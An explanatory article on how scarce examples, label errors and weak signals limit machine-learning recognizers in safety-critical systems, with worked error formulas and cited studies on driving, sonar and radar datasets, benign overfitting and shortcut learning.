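# Learning from sparse and noisy data in safety-critical autonomous systems

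## What counts as sparse or noisy data in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or harm the environment, such as aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and anti-lock brakes. Engineers now build machine learning into such systems, often to recognize what a camera, radar or sonar has picked up. The usual methods need many good examples to learn from. In several fields where mistakes can be fatal, good examples are few, or the relevant signal in each one is faint.

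Most of these recognizers are built by supervised learning. People collect examples, such as camera images, and label each with the right answer, for instance "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network with millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. These examples are called the training set. Engineers keep a separate test set to measure errors on new examples, and often a validation set for choosing settings during development. Success on new examples is called generalization, and it is what matters once the system is in use. A test score is a fair estimate of generalization only when the test examples resemble the conditions of use and are not near-copies of the training examples.

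The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the data as the specification, unlike in conventional engineering. Developers supply examples of pedestrians instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan, the specification is always incomplete.

### Three fields and their datasets

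Driverless cars have by far the most data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), whose figures run to early 2026, puts Tesla's collection at over 9 billion miles of human-supervised driving and Waymo's at over 100 million autonomous miles. The public datasets that most outside research depends on are tiny by comparison. One of the best known is KITTI, a set of street images that Penquitt, Klees and colleagues recently relabelled in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026).

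In sonar mine hunting, a vessel or underwater robot scans the seabed with sound, and software marks objects that might be mines. The sharpest images come from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of many successive pulses so that a small moving array acts like a long one. *Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the public collections, and the two made purely with synthetic aperture sonar hold only 129 and 611 images. Two papers from 2026 describe much larger synthetic aperture sonar datasets. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) releases images from real marine surveys, and *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) uses small patches that a simple detector cut out of larger seabed images.

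Synthetic aperture radar works the same way from the air, using radio waves, and can image the ground at night and through cloud. The task is to identify the vehicle in the image. Engineers call the software for both sonar and radar automatic target recognition (ATR). For more than 25 years, the standard benchmark for radar has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) compared MSTAR with a newer set, ATRNet-STAR.

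| Dataset | Size | Variety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 7,481 images | street scenes, seven object classes | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Side-scan mine detection (sonar) | 1,170 images | mine-like objects | Gomes and colleagues |
| SCTD 3.0 (sonar) | over 10,000 images | four seabed types, two frequency bands | Zhang |
| Seabed patches (sonar) | 500,000 patches | three locations | Moore and colleagues |
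| MSTAR (radar) | 3,671 training and 3,203 test images | ten vehicle types, one grass field | Shaya |
| ATRNet-STAR (radar) | 97,375 images | 40 vehicle types, five scenes | Shaya |

### Four kinds of scarcity

The size column is a poor guide to how much a system can learn from these datasets, because data can be insufficient in four ways.

Data is most plainly sparse when there are too few examples. Dstl's *Machine Learning with Limited Data*, a 2020 handbook from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the rule of thumb that deep neural networks need thousands of examples per class and older methods, such as decision trees, need hundreds. MSTAR has about 370 training images per vehicle type, which is too few by that rule, yet networks now score about 99% on it. The rule is only rough. Shaya also found that a network can reach much of that accuracy with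 the vehicle blanked out of the image, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

Labels can be scarce even when examples are plentiful. Dstl says this is common in defence, where armed forces hold large amounts of data, most of it without labels a learning algorithm could use, and labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Sonar images are even harder to label. Zhang warns that non-specialists easily misread them because sediment can bury an object, its appearance changes with the frequency of the sound, and different objects can look alike from some angles. The handbook sorts its methods by how much data there is and how much of it is labelled. These are sensible criteria, but a large, fully labelled dataset can still have too few examples of the cases that matter.

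Data can be sparse because they contain few examples of the class that matters. In the validation data of Moore and colleagues, there was one target for every 159 patches without one. A program that always answered "no target" would be right 99.4% of the time but would never find a mine. Researchers in this field therefore prefer to accuracy two other measures: precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of real targets that raise an alarm. Rare events are also scarce in road data. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a search of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult situations. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. The KITScenes LongTail set in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), built around rare events such as accidents and road closures, has a thousand nine-second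 scenarios, or two and a half hours of driving.

The last and most easily overlooked shortage is of independent conditions. MSTAR's images show the vehicles from almost every compass direction, but they all come from one field, and only two of the ten classes include more than one variant of the vehicle, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). Two pictures taken a degree apart are nearly identical. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists successive laser scans, similar city streets and opposite directions of travel along the same road as sources of redundancy in driving data. A car waiting at a red light also records the same scene repeatedly. *BLUE* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only about the square root of the number of frames in each such stretch, so a hundred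 frames become ten. The filter removed about 15% of the training set.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians have a way to count what near-copies are worth. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. Take *n* examples in equal groups of *m*, where any two examples in the same group have correlation *r* and examples in different groups have none. Then

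effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation within groups adds a covariance term for every pair of group members, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give this larger variance. The correlation *r* is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. The effective sample size is *n* when *r* = 0 and falls to the number of groups when *r* = 1, because all members of a group are then identical.

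Suppose a survey robot makes 100 passes over the seabed and records 100 video frames on each, with a correlation *r* of 0.9 between frames from the same pass. The 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 111, independent frames. Recording ten times as many frames per pass would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of passes divided by *r*, which is also about 111. Making 200 passes of 50 frames each, still 10,000 frames in all, would raise it to about 222.

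Small correlations within groups also reduce the effective sample size substantially when the groups are large. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain the formula with a medical trial in which four doctors each recruit 32 patients. A correlation of only 0.017 between patients of the same doctor reduces the effective sample size from 128 to 84. If half a million sonar patches came from three locations, with a correlation of 0.01 within each location, the effective sample size would be about 300.

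That last figure is an illustration, not a measurement of the sonar data. The formula is exact for averages, such as a measured error rate, but only a guide to how much a network can learn. It also assumes one fixed correlation within each group, whereas real video frames become less alike the further apart in time they are. Even so, data from new places and new days is more useful than extra frames.

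Near-duplicates also make test sets less reliable. Shaya notes that a random split of radar images puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures memorization. ATRNet-STAR's standard setting is a random 70/30 split. Moore and colleagues used a stricter split, training on two locations and testing on the third.

### Three kinds of noise

Noise enters through the sensor, through the labels and through the world itself.

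Sonar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interfering echoes, and reverberation, the lingering return of sound from the seabed and surface. Cameras lose contrast in fog, rain and darkness. Sonar also picks up clutter, which consists of real echoes from objects other than the target, such as rocks or debris. Gomes and colleagues list clutter among the causes of frequent false alarms. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random sensor noise but doesn't remove clutter, because a rock shaped like a mine will look like one in every measurement from the same angle.

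The usual yardstick for a weak signal is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In its original sense this is a ratio of powers:

SNR = *P*(signal) / *P*(noise)

Engineers usually quote the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal power divided by noise power. A signal a hundred times as powerful as the noise has an SNR of 20 decibels, one equal in power to the noise has an SNR of 0, and one with a tenth of the noise power has an SNR of −10.

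Power can mislead when the task is to tell similar things apart. MSTAR includes two Soviet tanks, the T62 and the T72. Both might stand out brightly from the grass while the difference between them stayed slight. For classification, the useful signal is the difference between the classes, and the noise is everything that varies within them. If some measured feature averages μ₁ for one class and μ₂ for the other, and has the same standard deviation σ in both, the separation is

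*d* = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

and *d*² corresponds to the power ratio. At *d* = 1 the two classes overlap heavily, and at *d* = 4 they barely touch. A vehicle's pose, its equipment and the ground under it all add to σ, even with a perfect sensor.

Label noise means wrong or inconsistent labels in the data. Penquitt and colleagues had people relabel KITTI from scratch, with at least 11 of them judging each object's class. This raised the number of labelled objects by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. The main fault in the original was missing labels; wrong classes were uncommon. However, many of the added objects were small or half-hidden, and some lay in zones that KITTI had marked as "don't care". When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, missing labels fell from 57% of the original total to 2.4%, with another 5.5% of boxes out of place and 1.2%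 in the wrong class. This stricter count is fairer to KITTI, but it leaves out distant pedestrians, who look small while a car still has plenty of time to brake. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study of pedestrians alone, had put missing and inaccurate labels at 18% or more. Expert reviewers found that the new KITTI labels still missed about 12% of visible objects.

Some outcomes cannot be predicted with certainty from the input. For example, an image of a pedestrian standing at the kerb is consistent with both stepping out and staying put. If three in ten people who look like this step out, the best forecast, "stays", is wrong three times in ten. More data can make the estimate of that 30% more precise, but it cannot lower the error rate. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from missing information epistemic. The boundary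 between the two depends on what the system can observe. In an example from the National Academies report, a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Another million images of equally blurred objects might not help, but slowing down and driving closer probably will.

### Why engineers cannot simply collect more

Dstl's handbook says the best remedy for limited data is to collect and label more, but that this is impossible or too expensive for many defence problems. Defence analysts often look for rare objects or for events that have never happened before, and more funding can't provide images of these.

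Data can be sparse simply because it is slow and expensive to collect. Synthetic aperture sonar works only if the vessel moves slowly, on a straight track and in calm water, and Zhang reports that a day at sea often yields just a few dozen usable images. At 30 a day, 10,000 images would take more than 330 successful days; the actual collection has run since 2023. Realistic targets to put on the seabed are also expensive to make. American and NATO naval laboratories ran controlled mine-detection trials years ago, but secrecy has kept most of the data from the public, and the released versions typically contain hundreds to a few thousand target images.

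On the road, data are hard to collect mainly because of the danger. Developers cannot ethically send children running in front of cars, so they wait for rare events to occur or use simulation. Fleets cover enormous distances, but this helps less than it might because cars mostly record ordinary driving. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who served on the National Academies committee, made a related complaint in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). He said that training data are often a side effect of ordinary business, and that nobody has planned them to cover the conditions in which the system will work.

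### How accurate is accurate enough?

Scarcity and noise matter more in safety-critical systems because the standard is higher. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, researchers regard an error rate of 5% as excellent. The National Academies committee contrasts this with the methods of safety-critical software, which allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers want errors of one in a billion. That error rate is 50 million times lower than 5%. For two equally common classes with bell-shaped spreads, it would need a separation *d* of about 12.

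The comparison is loose because neither source gives a unit for the one-in-a-billion figure. Safety standards commonly use dangerous failures per hour of operation, while benchmarks use wrong answers per image. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 wrong answers an hour. Most would do no harm, since a later frame or another sensor can correct them. But neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together, for the same reason that they add so little as training data. A system can be far safer than its recognizer, but how much safer depends on whether the recognizer's errors are independent.

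Even so, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and wants designers to assume that perception will often be uncertain. Checking a rate as low as one in a billion by testing is also hard. Commercial aviation is an example of what the older discipline can achieve. At the 2022 fatal accident rate for jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

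Dietterich traces part of the difference to what each profession measures. Machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, which a rare class barely affects, while safety engineers look at the worst case. Pappas adds that safety engineers narrow the conditions of use until they can meet the standard, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build a single model that works in every environment. The approved conditions are called the operational design domain. A car limited to dry freeways in daylight has a small domain, so its developers need examples of fewer conditions.

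## How do few examples and weak signals cause errors?

More data can remove errors that occur because the training set is too small or too noisy to reveal the best rule, but not errors caused by overlap between the classes. In one simple case, we can calculate how much each cause adds to the error rate with a few lines of algebra.

### A worked example

Suppose a sensor records *d* numbers for each object, where *d* now means the number of dimensions rather than the separation defined earlier. Objects belong to two equally common classes, whose readings scatter around the points **u** and −**u**. The scatter is bell-shaped and independent in each dimension, with standard deviation *s*. The ratio *a* = |**u**|/*s* compares the strength of the signal with the noise in one dimension. The centres lie 2|**u**| apart, so the earlier separation equals 2*a*.

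An engineer who knew **u** could achieve the lowest error rate possible with this sensor by classifying each new reading by the sign of its component along **u**. In that direction, the positive class has mean |**u**| and standard deviation *s*, so the probability of misclassifying a reading is Φ(−*a*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

In practice the engineer has to estimate **u** from *n* labelled examples. The simplest way is to reverse the sign of every example from the negative class, so that all of them centre on **u**, and take the average, **w**. Averaging cuts the noise in each dimension from *s* to *s*/√*n*, but the squared errors add up to *s*²*d*/*n* across all *d* dimensions. With 50 examples, 1,000 dimensions and *a* = 2, the signal's squared length is 4*s*² and the error's is 20*s*². So **w** points mostly in a random direction,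 even though its error in any single dimension is small.

The classifier scores a new reading **x** by the inner product **w**·**x**, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. For the positive class, this score has a mean of about |**u**|² and a standard deviation of *s*|**w**|, where |**w**|² is about |**u**|² + *s*²*d*/*n*. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

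error ≈ Φ(−*a*² / √(*a*² + *d*/*n*))

As *n* grows, *d*/*n* vanishes and the error falls to Φ(−*a*). For *d* = 1,000 the formula gives these values, with the part that more data could remove in brackets:

| Training examples | Error at *a* = 2 | Error at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% (18 points) | 41% (25 points) |
| 500 | 5.1% (2.8 points) | 28% (12 points) |
| 5,000 | 2.5% (0.3 points) | 18% (2.2 points) |
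| unlimited | 2.3% | 16% |

A team with 5,000 examples of the weaker signal could lower its error by about two percentage points by collecting more. Reducing the other 16 points requires a better measurement, such as a sharper sensor or a second view of the object. Five hundred examples at *a* = 2 give a lower error than any number at *a* = 1. Engineers don't know the error floor in advance, but they can train on growing subsets of their data and plot the test error. If the curve has flattened, more of the same data will probably not help that model.

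The number of examples and the strength of the signal enter the formula together. Across all dimensions the noise has power *s*²*d*, so the power ratio is |**u**|²/(*s*²*d*). Theorists who study neural networks define the signal-to-noise ratio as the square root of this,

SNR = |**u**| / (*s*√*d*)

so their SNR² is the ordinary power ratio. In these terms,

error ≈ Φ(−*a* / √(1 + 1/(*n*·SNR²)))

The error is close to its floor when *n*·SNR² is well above 1, and the average is mostly noise when *n*·SNR² is well below 1. At *a* = 2, the power ratio is 0.004, or −24 decibels, so *n*·SNR² reaches 1 at 250 examples, where the error is 7.9%. At *a* = 1, it reaches 1 at 1,000 examples, where the error is still 24%. Halving the signal's amplitude quadruples the number of examples needed to estimate its direction equally well, and also raises the error floor.

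### What a wrong label costs

Now suppose that a fraction *q* of the training labels are wrong, at random. After the engineer reverses the signs, a wrongly labelled example centres on −**u** instead of **u**. The average then centres on (1 − *q*)**u** − *q***u**, which is (1 − 2*q*)**u**. The signal has shrunk and the noise has not. Only the direction of **w** matters for classification, so the effect is the same as having fewer correctly labelled examples:

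equivalent clean examples ≈ *n*(1 − 2*q*)²

When 10% of labels are wrong, a dataset is as useful as a correctly labeled one 64% of its size. That figure falls to 36% when 20% of labels are wrong, and to 4% when 40% are wrong. In the example with *a* = 2 and 500 training examples, flipping 20% of the labels raises the error from 5.1% to 9.8%.

The same factor appears in much more general theory. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a classical bound in which the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2*q*)². *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which studies the training of language models, derives *n*(1 − 2*q*)² in a different way. A learner can correct its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, so that random label flips cancel out on average. The correction divides by 1 − 2*q*, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1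 − 2*q*)².

Labels that are usually wrong can still be useful for training. In *Who Said What* (2017), training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits whose labels were right only 20% of the time gave about the same test error as training on 1,000 correctly labeled images. Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so each label still carried a little information. A calculation based on that information predicted that the noisy set would be equivalent to 1,148 correctly labeled images, close to the observed 1,000.

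Random flips are the mildest form of label noise because they cancel out as the data grows. If annotators always mistake one type of rock for a mine, however, the average shifts towards that type of rock, and more labels from the same annotators only make the wrong estimate more precise. The formula doesn't cover such systematic errors, or missing labels, which were the main fault in KITTI.

Wrong labels in the test set distort the measured error without changing the classifier. If a fraction *q* of test labels are wrong at random and the true error is *e*, the measured error is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*e*. A classifier with a true error of 2.3% would have a measured error of 11.8% on a test set with 10% wrong labels.

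### Dimensions and small samples

Statisticians worked out much of this long before deep learning. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) restates a formula from Raudys's 1967 work that reduces to the one above when the noise is the same in every direction. It also shows that the nominal number of dimensions can be very misleading when the features are correlated.

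In one of his examples, two classes differ in 100 features that tend to rise and fall together, and the lowest possible error is 3%. The averaging classifier reaches 3.2% with only five examples per class, because the data varies mostly along a single direction and the classes differ along it too. In another example, with the same number of features and the same lowest possible error, the classifier's error is still 49.7%, close to chance, after 200 examples per class. This is because the classes differ along a direction in which the data hardly varies, and errors in estimating all the other directions outweigh the difference. The number of pixels in an image is therefore a poor guide to how many images a recognizer needs.

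A more sophisticated classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, can reduce the error in the bad case. It estimates how the features vary together as well as the centre of each class, and it gives less weight to large random variations. With 200 examples per class, its expected error is 5.8% in both cases. But the extra estimates can add error when examples are few. *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) gives a case with ten features, 20 examples per class and *a* = 1, where Fisher's discriminant has an error of 21.9%. Plain averaging has an error of 18.6% with the same 40 examples if the noise is equal and independent in every feature, because it assumes this instead of estimating it.

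More flexible methods need even more data. In simulations with eight features and 400 examples per class, Jain and Raudys report that Fisher's discriminant made at most 5% more errors than it would with unlimited data. A method similar to copying the label of the nearest training example made about twice as many errors as the ideal.

Adding features can also increase errors. A feature with no signal adds one to *d* and nothing to *a*, so it adds only noise. In the worked example, removing 900 useless features out of 1,000 would help as much as collecting ten times as many examples. Real features usually carry some signal, and designers tend to add the best ones first. Accuracy then rises at first and falls as they add more, which pattern-recognition researchers call peaking.

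The 1992 paper's results for nearly solvable problems matter most for safety-critical systems. With 50 features and 30 examples per class, the error rate roughly doubles from a floor of 20% to 41%, but it rises 52-fold from a floor of 0.1% to 5.2%. Similarly, in the worked example, the floor at *a* = 6 is one error in a billion, the figure that safety engineers quote, but 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions would give about 750 in a billion. Clean data alone does not guarantee a low error rate, because a small training set can raise the rate far above the floor.

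Formulas of this kind assume bell-shaped classes. Another approach assumes almost nothing about the data and calculates how many examples would be enough in the worst case, but its answers are usually far too high. For a small network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, a standard bound required 2,185,606 examples to guarantee a 5% error. Jain and Raudys cite an experiment that reached this error with 8,800.

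### What happens in neural networks

Aircraft inspection provides a simple test of whether data quantity and noise affect neural networks in similar ways. Inspectors use ultrasound or electrical probes to find cracks without disassembling parts. As Lindgren (2023) explains in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, the safety of an aircraft depends on knowing how reliably they do this. Actual flaws are scarce because when cracks start to appear across a fleet, engineers modify or replace the part before many more develop.

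*Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics* (Lindgren, 2023) describes an experiment that used simulated data to train a network to predict stress intensity, a measure of how strongly a crack concentrates stress at its tip. Training sets ranged from 50 to 14,000 examples, and signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 10:1 to no noise. According to Lindgren's slides, *Intelligence Augmentation for Aviation-based NDE Data* (2023), the network was trained 50 times for each combination, with the same starting parameters but a different sample of training data each time.

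The average error fell with more data and less noise, but even without noise, some small training sets produced errors far above the average. Lindgren compares these outliers to large missed flaws, and argues that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspector could miss, not the smallest one he can find. An average over many training runs would hide this danger, because a developer with 50 examples has only one sample and cannot know whether it was a lucky one. The study probably understates the problem because it used clean simulations with added bell-shaped noise, while real cracks of the same size can give quite different readings.

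Adding examples and reducing noise can affect networks differently. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained groups of networks on separately corrupted copies of the same data and measured how similar their internal representations were. Similarity rose steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio. As the training set grew, similarity fell and then rose again, reaching its lowest point near the size at which the networks could only just fit every example. Test error often peaks near that point too, in a pattern called double descent. Greater similarity did not always go with lower test error, so agreement between several networks is weak evidence that they are right.

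### How gradient descent memorizes noise

Many large networks do well on new examples even after fitting their training sets perfectly, noise included. Older textbooks treated such a fit as a sure sign of overfitting. Theorists call the overfitting benign when the network still does well on new examples, and harmful when its errors on them stay high. Several groups have studied the same artificial problem to find where benign overfitting becomes harmful.

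*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses artificial data modelled on images, where some patches show the object and others show irrelevant background. Each example has two patches of *d* numbers, in random order. One patch is **u** or −**u**, depending on the class, and the other is random noise with standard deviation *s* in each dimension. Unlike in the worked example, the noise never overlaps the signal. A network that learned to detect **u** would make no errors, so any errors come from learning something other than **u**.

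The network has a layer of filters, each a list of *d* numbers. It computes the inner product of each filter with each patch, then applies an activation function that turns negative values into zero. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the filters in small steps that reduce the loss on the training set. Each step adds multiples of the training patches to the filters, so a filter always consists of its random starting values, some amount of **u**, and some amount of each example's noise patch. Cao and colleagues track the amount of **u**, which measures how much signal the filter has learned, separately from the amounts of the noise patches, which measure how much noise it has memorized.

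The two kinds of learning compete. All *n* examples contain the same signal, so together they push the filter along **u** at a rate proportional to |**u**|². A noise patch appears in only one example, so its push has a weight of 1/*n*. But noise patches are long, with a squared length of about *s*²*d*, and each pushes at a rate proportional to *s*²*d*/*n*. Dividing one rate by the other gives

|**u**|² ÷ (*s*²*d*/*n*) = *n*·SNR²

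which is the same quantity as in the worked example.

This explanation depends on the activation function, which in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) squares positive values. A filter that already responds to a pattern then gets larger updates towards it, so the filters' responses to both signal and noise grow exponentially. Whichever grows large first fits the training labels, after which the loss approaches zero and the updates shrink. If *n*·SNR² is too small, noise grows large first, and the network stops learning before it has picked up the signal.

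Memorized noise doesn't help the network with new examples. In a space with many dimensions, two random patches are almost always nearly at right angles, so a new noise patch has little in common with those the network has seen. The network's response to it is close to random, and the response to the signal is too weak to correct it. Huang and colleagues prove that in this regime ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss arbitrarily small while the test error stays at 24% or more.

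The same geometry explains how overfitting can be benign. A wrongly labelled example contradicts the signal, so the network can fit it only by memorizing its noise patch. When the signal is strong enough, this does little damage, because hardly any new example resembles that patch. In a simulation from *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on 20 examples with a 10% label-flip rate reached nearly zero training loss. Its test error still fell to 10%, the lowest possible when a tenth of the test labels are wrong too. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) proves similar results for linear classifiers under much weaker assumptions about the noise. The patches need not follow a bell curve or be equally long, provided that they are nearly at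 right angles to one another.

### Where the boundary lies

The network papers agree that a boundary exists, but they put it in different places.

| Source | Activation for positive values | Wrong training labels | Overfitting is benign when this is large | Error or loss when it is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | raised to a power *q* above 2 | none | *n*·SNR^*q* | test loss stays above a constant |
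| Huang and colleagues | squared | none in the data | *n*·SNR² | test error of at least 24% |
| Kou and colleagues | unchanged (ReLU) | a fraction *p* | *n*·*d*·SNR⁴ | test error of at least *p* + 10 points |

The differences come from how strongly the activation amplifies early gaps in filter responses. Signals in this regime are shorter than noise patches, so filters initially respond to them less. A higher activation power widens this gap, and the network needs more examples to overcome it.

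With the plain ReLU activation, the most common of the three, the push does not depend on how strongly the filter already responds, so signal and noise grow in a fixed proportion and the filter behaves much like the simple average in the worked example. The earlier formula contains the boundary that Kou and colleagues found. When data is scarce, *d*/*n* is much larger than *a*², and the error is about Φ(−*a*²√(*n*/*d*)). The square of the number in brackets is *na*⁴/*d*, which equals *n*·*d*·SNR⁴.

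*n*·SNR² compares the signal in a learned average with the noise in it. A classifier can sometimes tolerate a noisy average, so no single value of *n*·SNR² is a threshold for every problem. With 50 examples in 10,000 dimensions and *a* = 6, *n*·SNR² is only 0.18, but the worked formula gives an error of 1%. The error is low because the classes are so far apart that even a poor estimate of the direction separates them.

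These results explain how overfitting becomes harmful, but they don't help much in deciding how many images to collect. At an SNR of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, with every unknown constant set to one, the boundary would be at about 1,000 examples for a cubed activation, 100 for a squared one and 10 for ReLU. The constants are also not actually one, since in an experiment by Huang and colleagues with 200 examples and 2,000 dimensions, *n*·SNR² was 1.6, yet ordinary training still memorized mostly noise.

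The proofs also require data with very many dimensions. For a cubed activation, Cao and colleagues assume that *d* is at least of the order of *n*⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters. With 100 examples, that means more than 100 million dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) criticizes nearly all the theory of benign overfitting in networks for the same reason, and argues that data with a fixed number of dimensions is often more realistic. As a dataset of fixed dimension grows, its examples get closer together, so memorizing one is more likely to affect its neighbours.

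### Flipping labels on purpose

If a network learns more noise than signal because it finishes fitting the training data too soon, one remedy is to keep it from finishing. Huang and colleagues analysed one such method, label noise gradient descent. Before every training update, it flips each label with a small probability, drawing new flips each time.

Unlike the damage described earlier, these label flips are temporary. A network can memorize a label that is permanently wrong, but not one that is usually right and occasionally reversed. Suppose the network has memorized an example's noise patch and classifies the example with confidence. While the label is correct, the loss on that example is small, so the weight update is small too. When the label flips, the network's confident prediction disagrees with it, and a large update undoes some of the memorization. The amount of memorized noise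 therefore fluctuates around a constant level.

The signal avoids this because all the examples share it. At any step only a few labels are reversed, and the rest outweigh them. The loss never gets close to zero, so the updates don't fade, and the signal keeps growing until it determines the output. Huang and colleagues prove that the test error then falls to at most 2exp(−*Cd*/*n*²), where *C* is a positive constant, which is tiny when *d* is much larger than *n*². On the same data, the test error of ordinary training stays at 24% or worse.

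In their simulation with 200 examples and a label-flip rate of 10%, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. They also trained a standard image network on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with noise added to the fine detail. Flipping labels improved accuracy at every noise level, and the improvement grew as the noise increased.

The method adds almost no computation per step, although it may need more steps. It is unknown whether it would help with sonar or radar. The proof covers a two-layer network with a squared activation and a signal that is identical in every example of a class, whereas a real mine looks different from different angles. The flip rate must also be high enough for the proof to apply but low enough that it doesn't obscure the signal. A team with a few hundred images could reasonably try the method, as long as it judges the result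 on separate test data, because the method raises the training loss by design.

### Is harmful overfitting rare in practice?

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting this theory predicts. They also cite experiments in which memorization helped. Many datasets have a long tail of unusual examples, such as badly written digits, and networks that memorize them do better on other unusual ones.

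Xu and Chen trace the mismatch to the earlier models' assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class, which means that memorizing it cannot help the network identify the class. Real variation differs between classes. Handwritten sevens, for example, vary in different ways from handwritten threes. Xu and Chen therefore let each class have its own pattern of noise, and prove that overfitting is harmful only when the network fails in both of the ways it could classify correctly. The first is to learn the main signal, as in the earlier models. If that signal is too weak, the network can still classify unusual examples correctly when their noise resembles the memorized noise of their own class more than that of the others.

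Their simulations used five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class. When the noise differed enough between classes, accuracy was close to the best possible even with almost no main signal. On real images of digits and objects, they scored each training example by how much it added to the measured variation of its class. Removing high-scoring examples, which tended to look odd, hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of low-scoring ones. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the networks used the mechanism in the proof.

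The refined model is less reassuring about rare targets, because success on unusual examples depends on the size of their class relative to the others. Growing every class at the same rate does not help through this mechanism, and in the simulations accuracy stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. If only the common class grows, the bound on errors for unusual members of the rare class gets worse, because the network's memories of the common class start to dominate. In sonar mine hunting, collecting more images of empty seabed could therefore make an unusual mine harder to recognize. This is only a possibility, because the theorem gives just an upper limit on the error.

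The objection also depends on how one defines noise. Under the definition used for SNR, variation that differs between classes is partly signal, because it carries information about the class. Whether that signal is useful depends on its source. A badly written seven will have much the same shape next year. The ground behind a tank in a radar image may also differ between classes, and a network can memorize it just as easily. That memorization would look benign on a test set from the same field.

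## What does a network learn when its training data are too narrow?

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the engineers want the system to recognize, such as the ground behind a tank. If every T72 in the training set stood on wetter grass than every T62, a network could lower its training loss just as much by using the grass as by using the shape of the turret, and the grass might be easier to learn.

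In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network had no way to learn from the pictures that shape was the right one. Most people would go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position.

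One network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network did fairly well on scans from those hospitals but worse on scans from new ones.

Narrow datasets offer many such cues because they contain few independent conditions. Suppose an engineer records two types of vehicle in *m* separate sessions each. Each session has incidental properties, such as whether the ground is damp or dry, with both outcomes equally likely. The chance that any one property separates the two types perfectly is 2^(1 − 2*m*). With one session per type, about 500 out of 1,000 such properties would work as shortcuts. With two sessions per type, about 125 would work, and with five, about two, regardless of how many pictures the engineer takes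 in each session.

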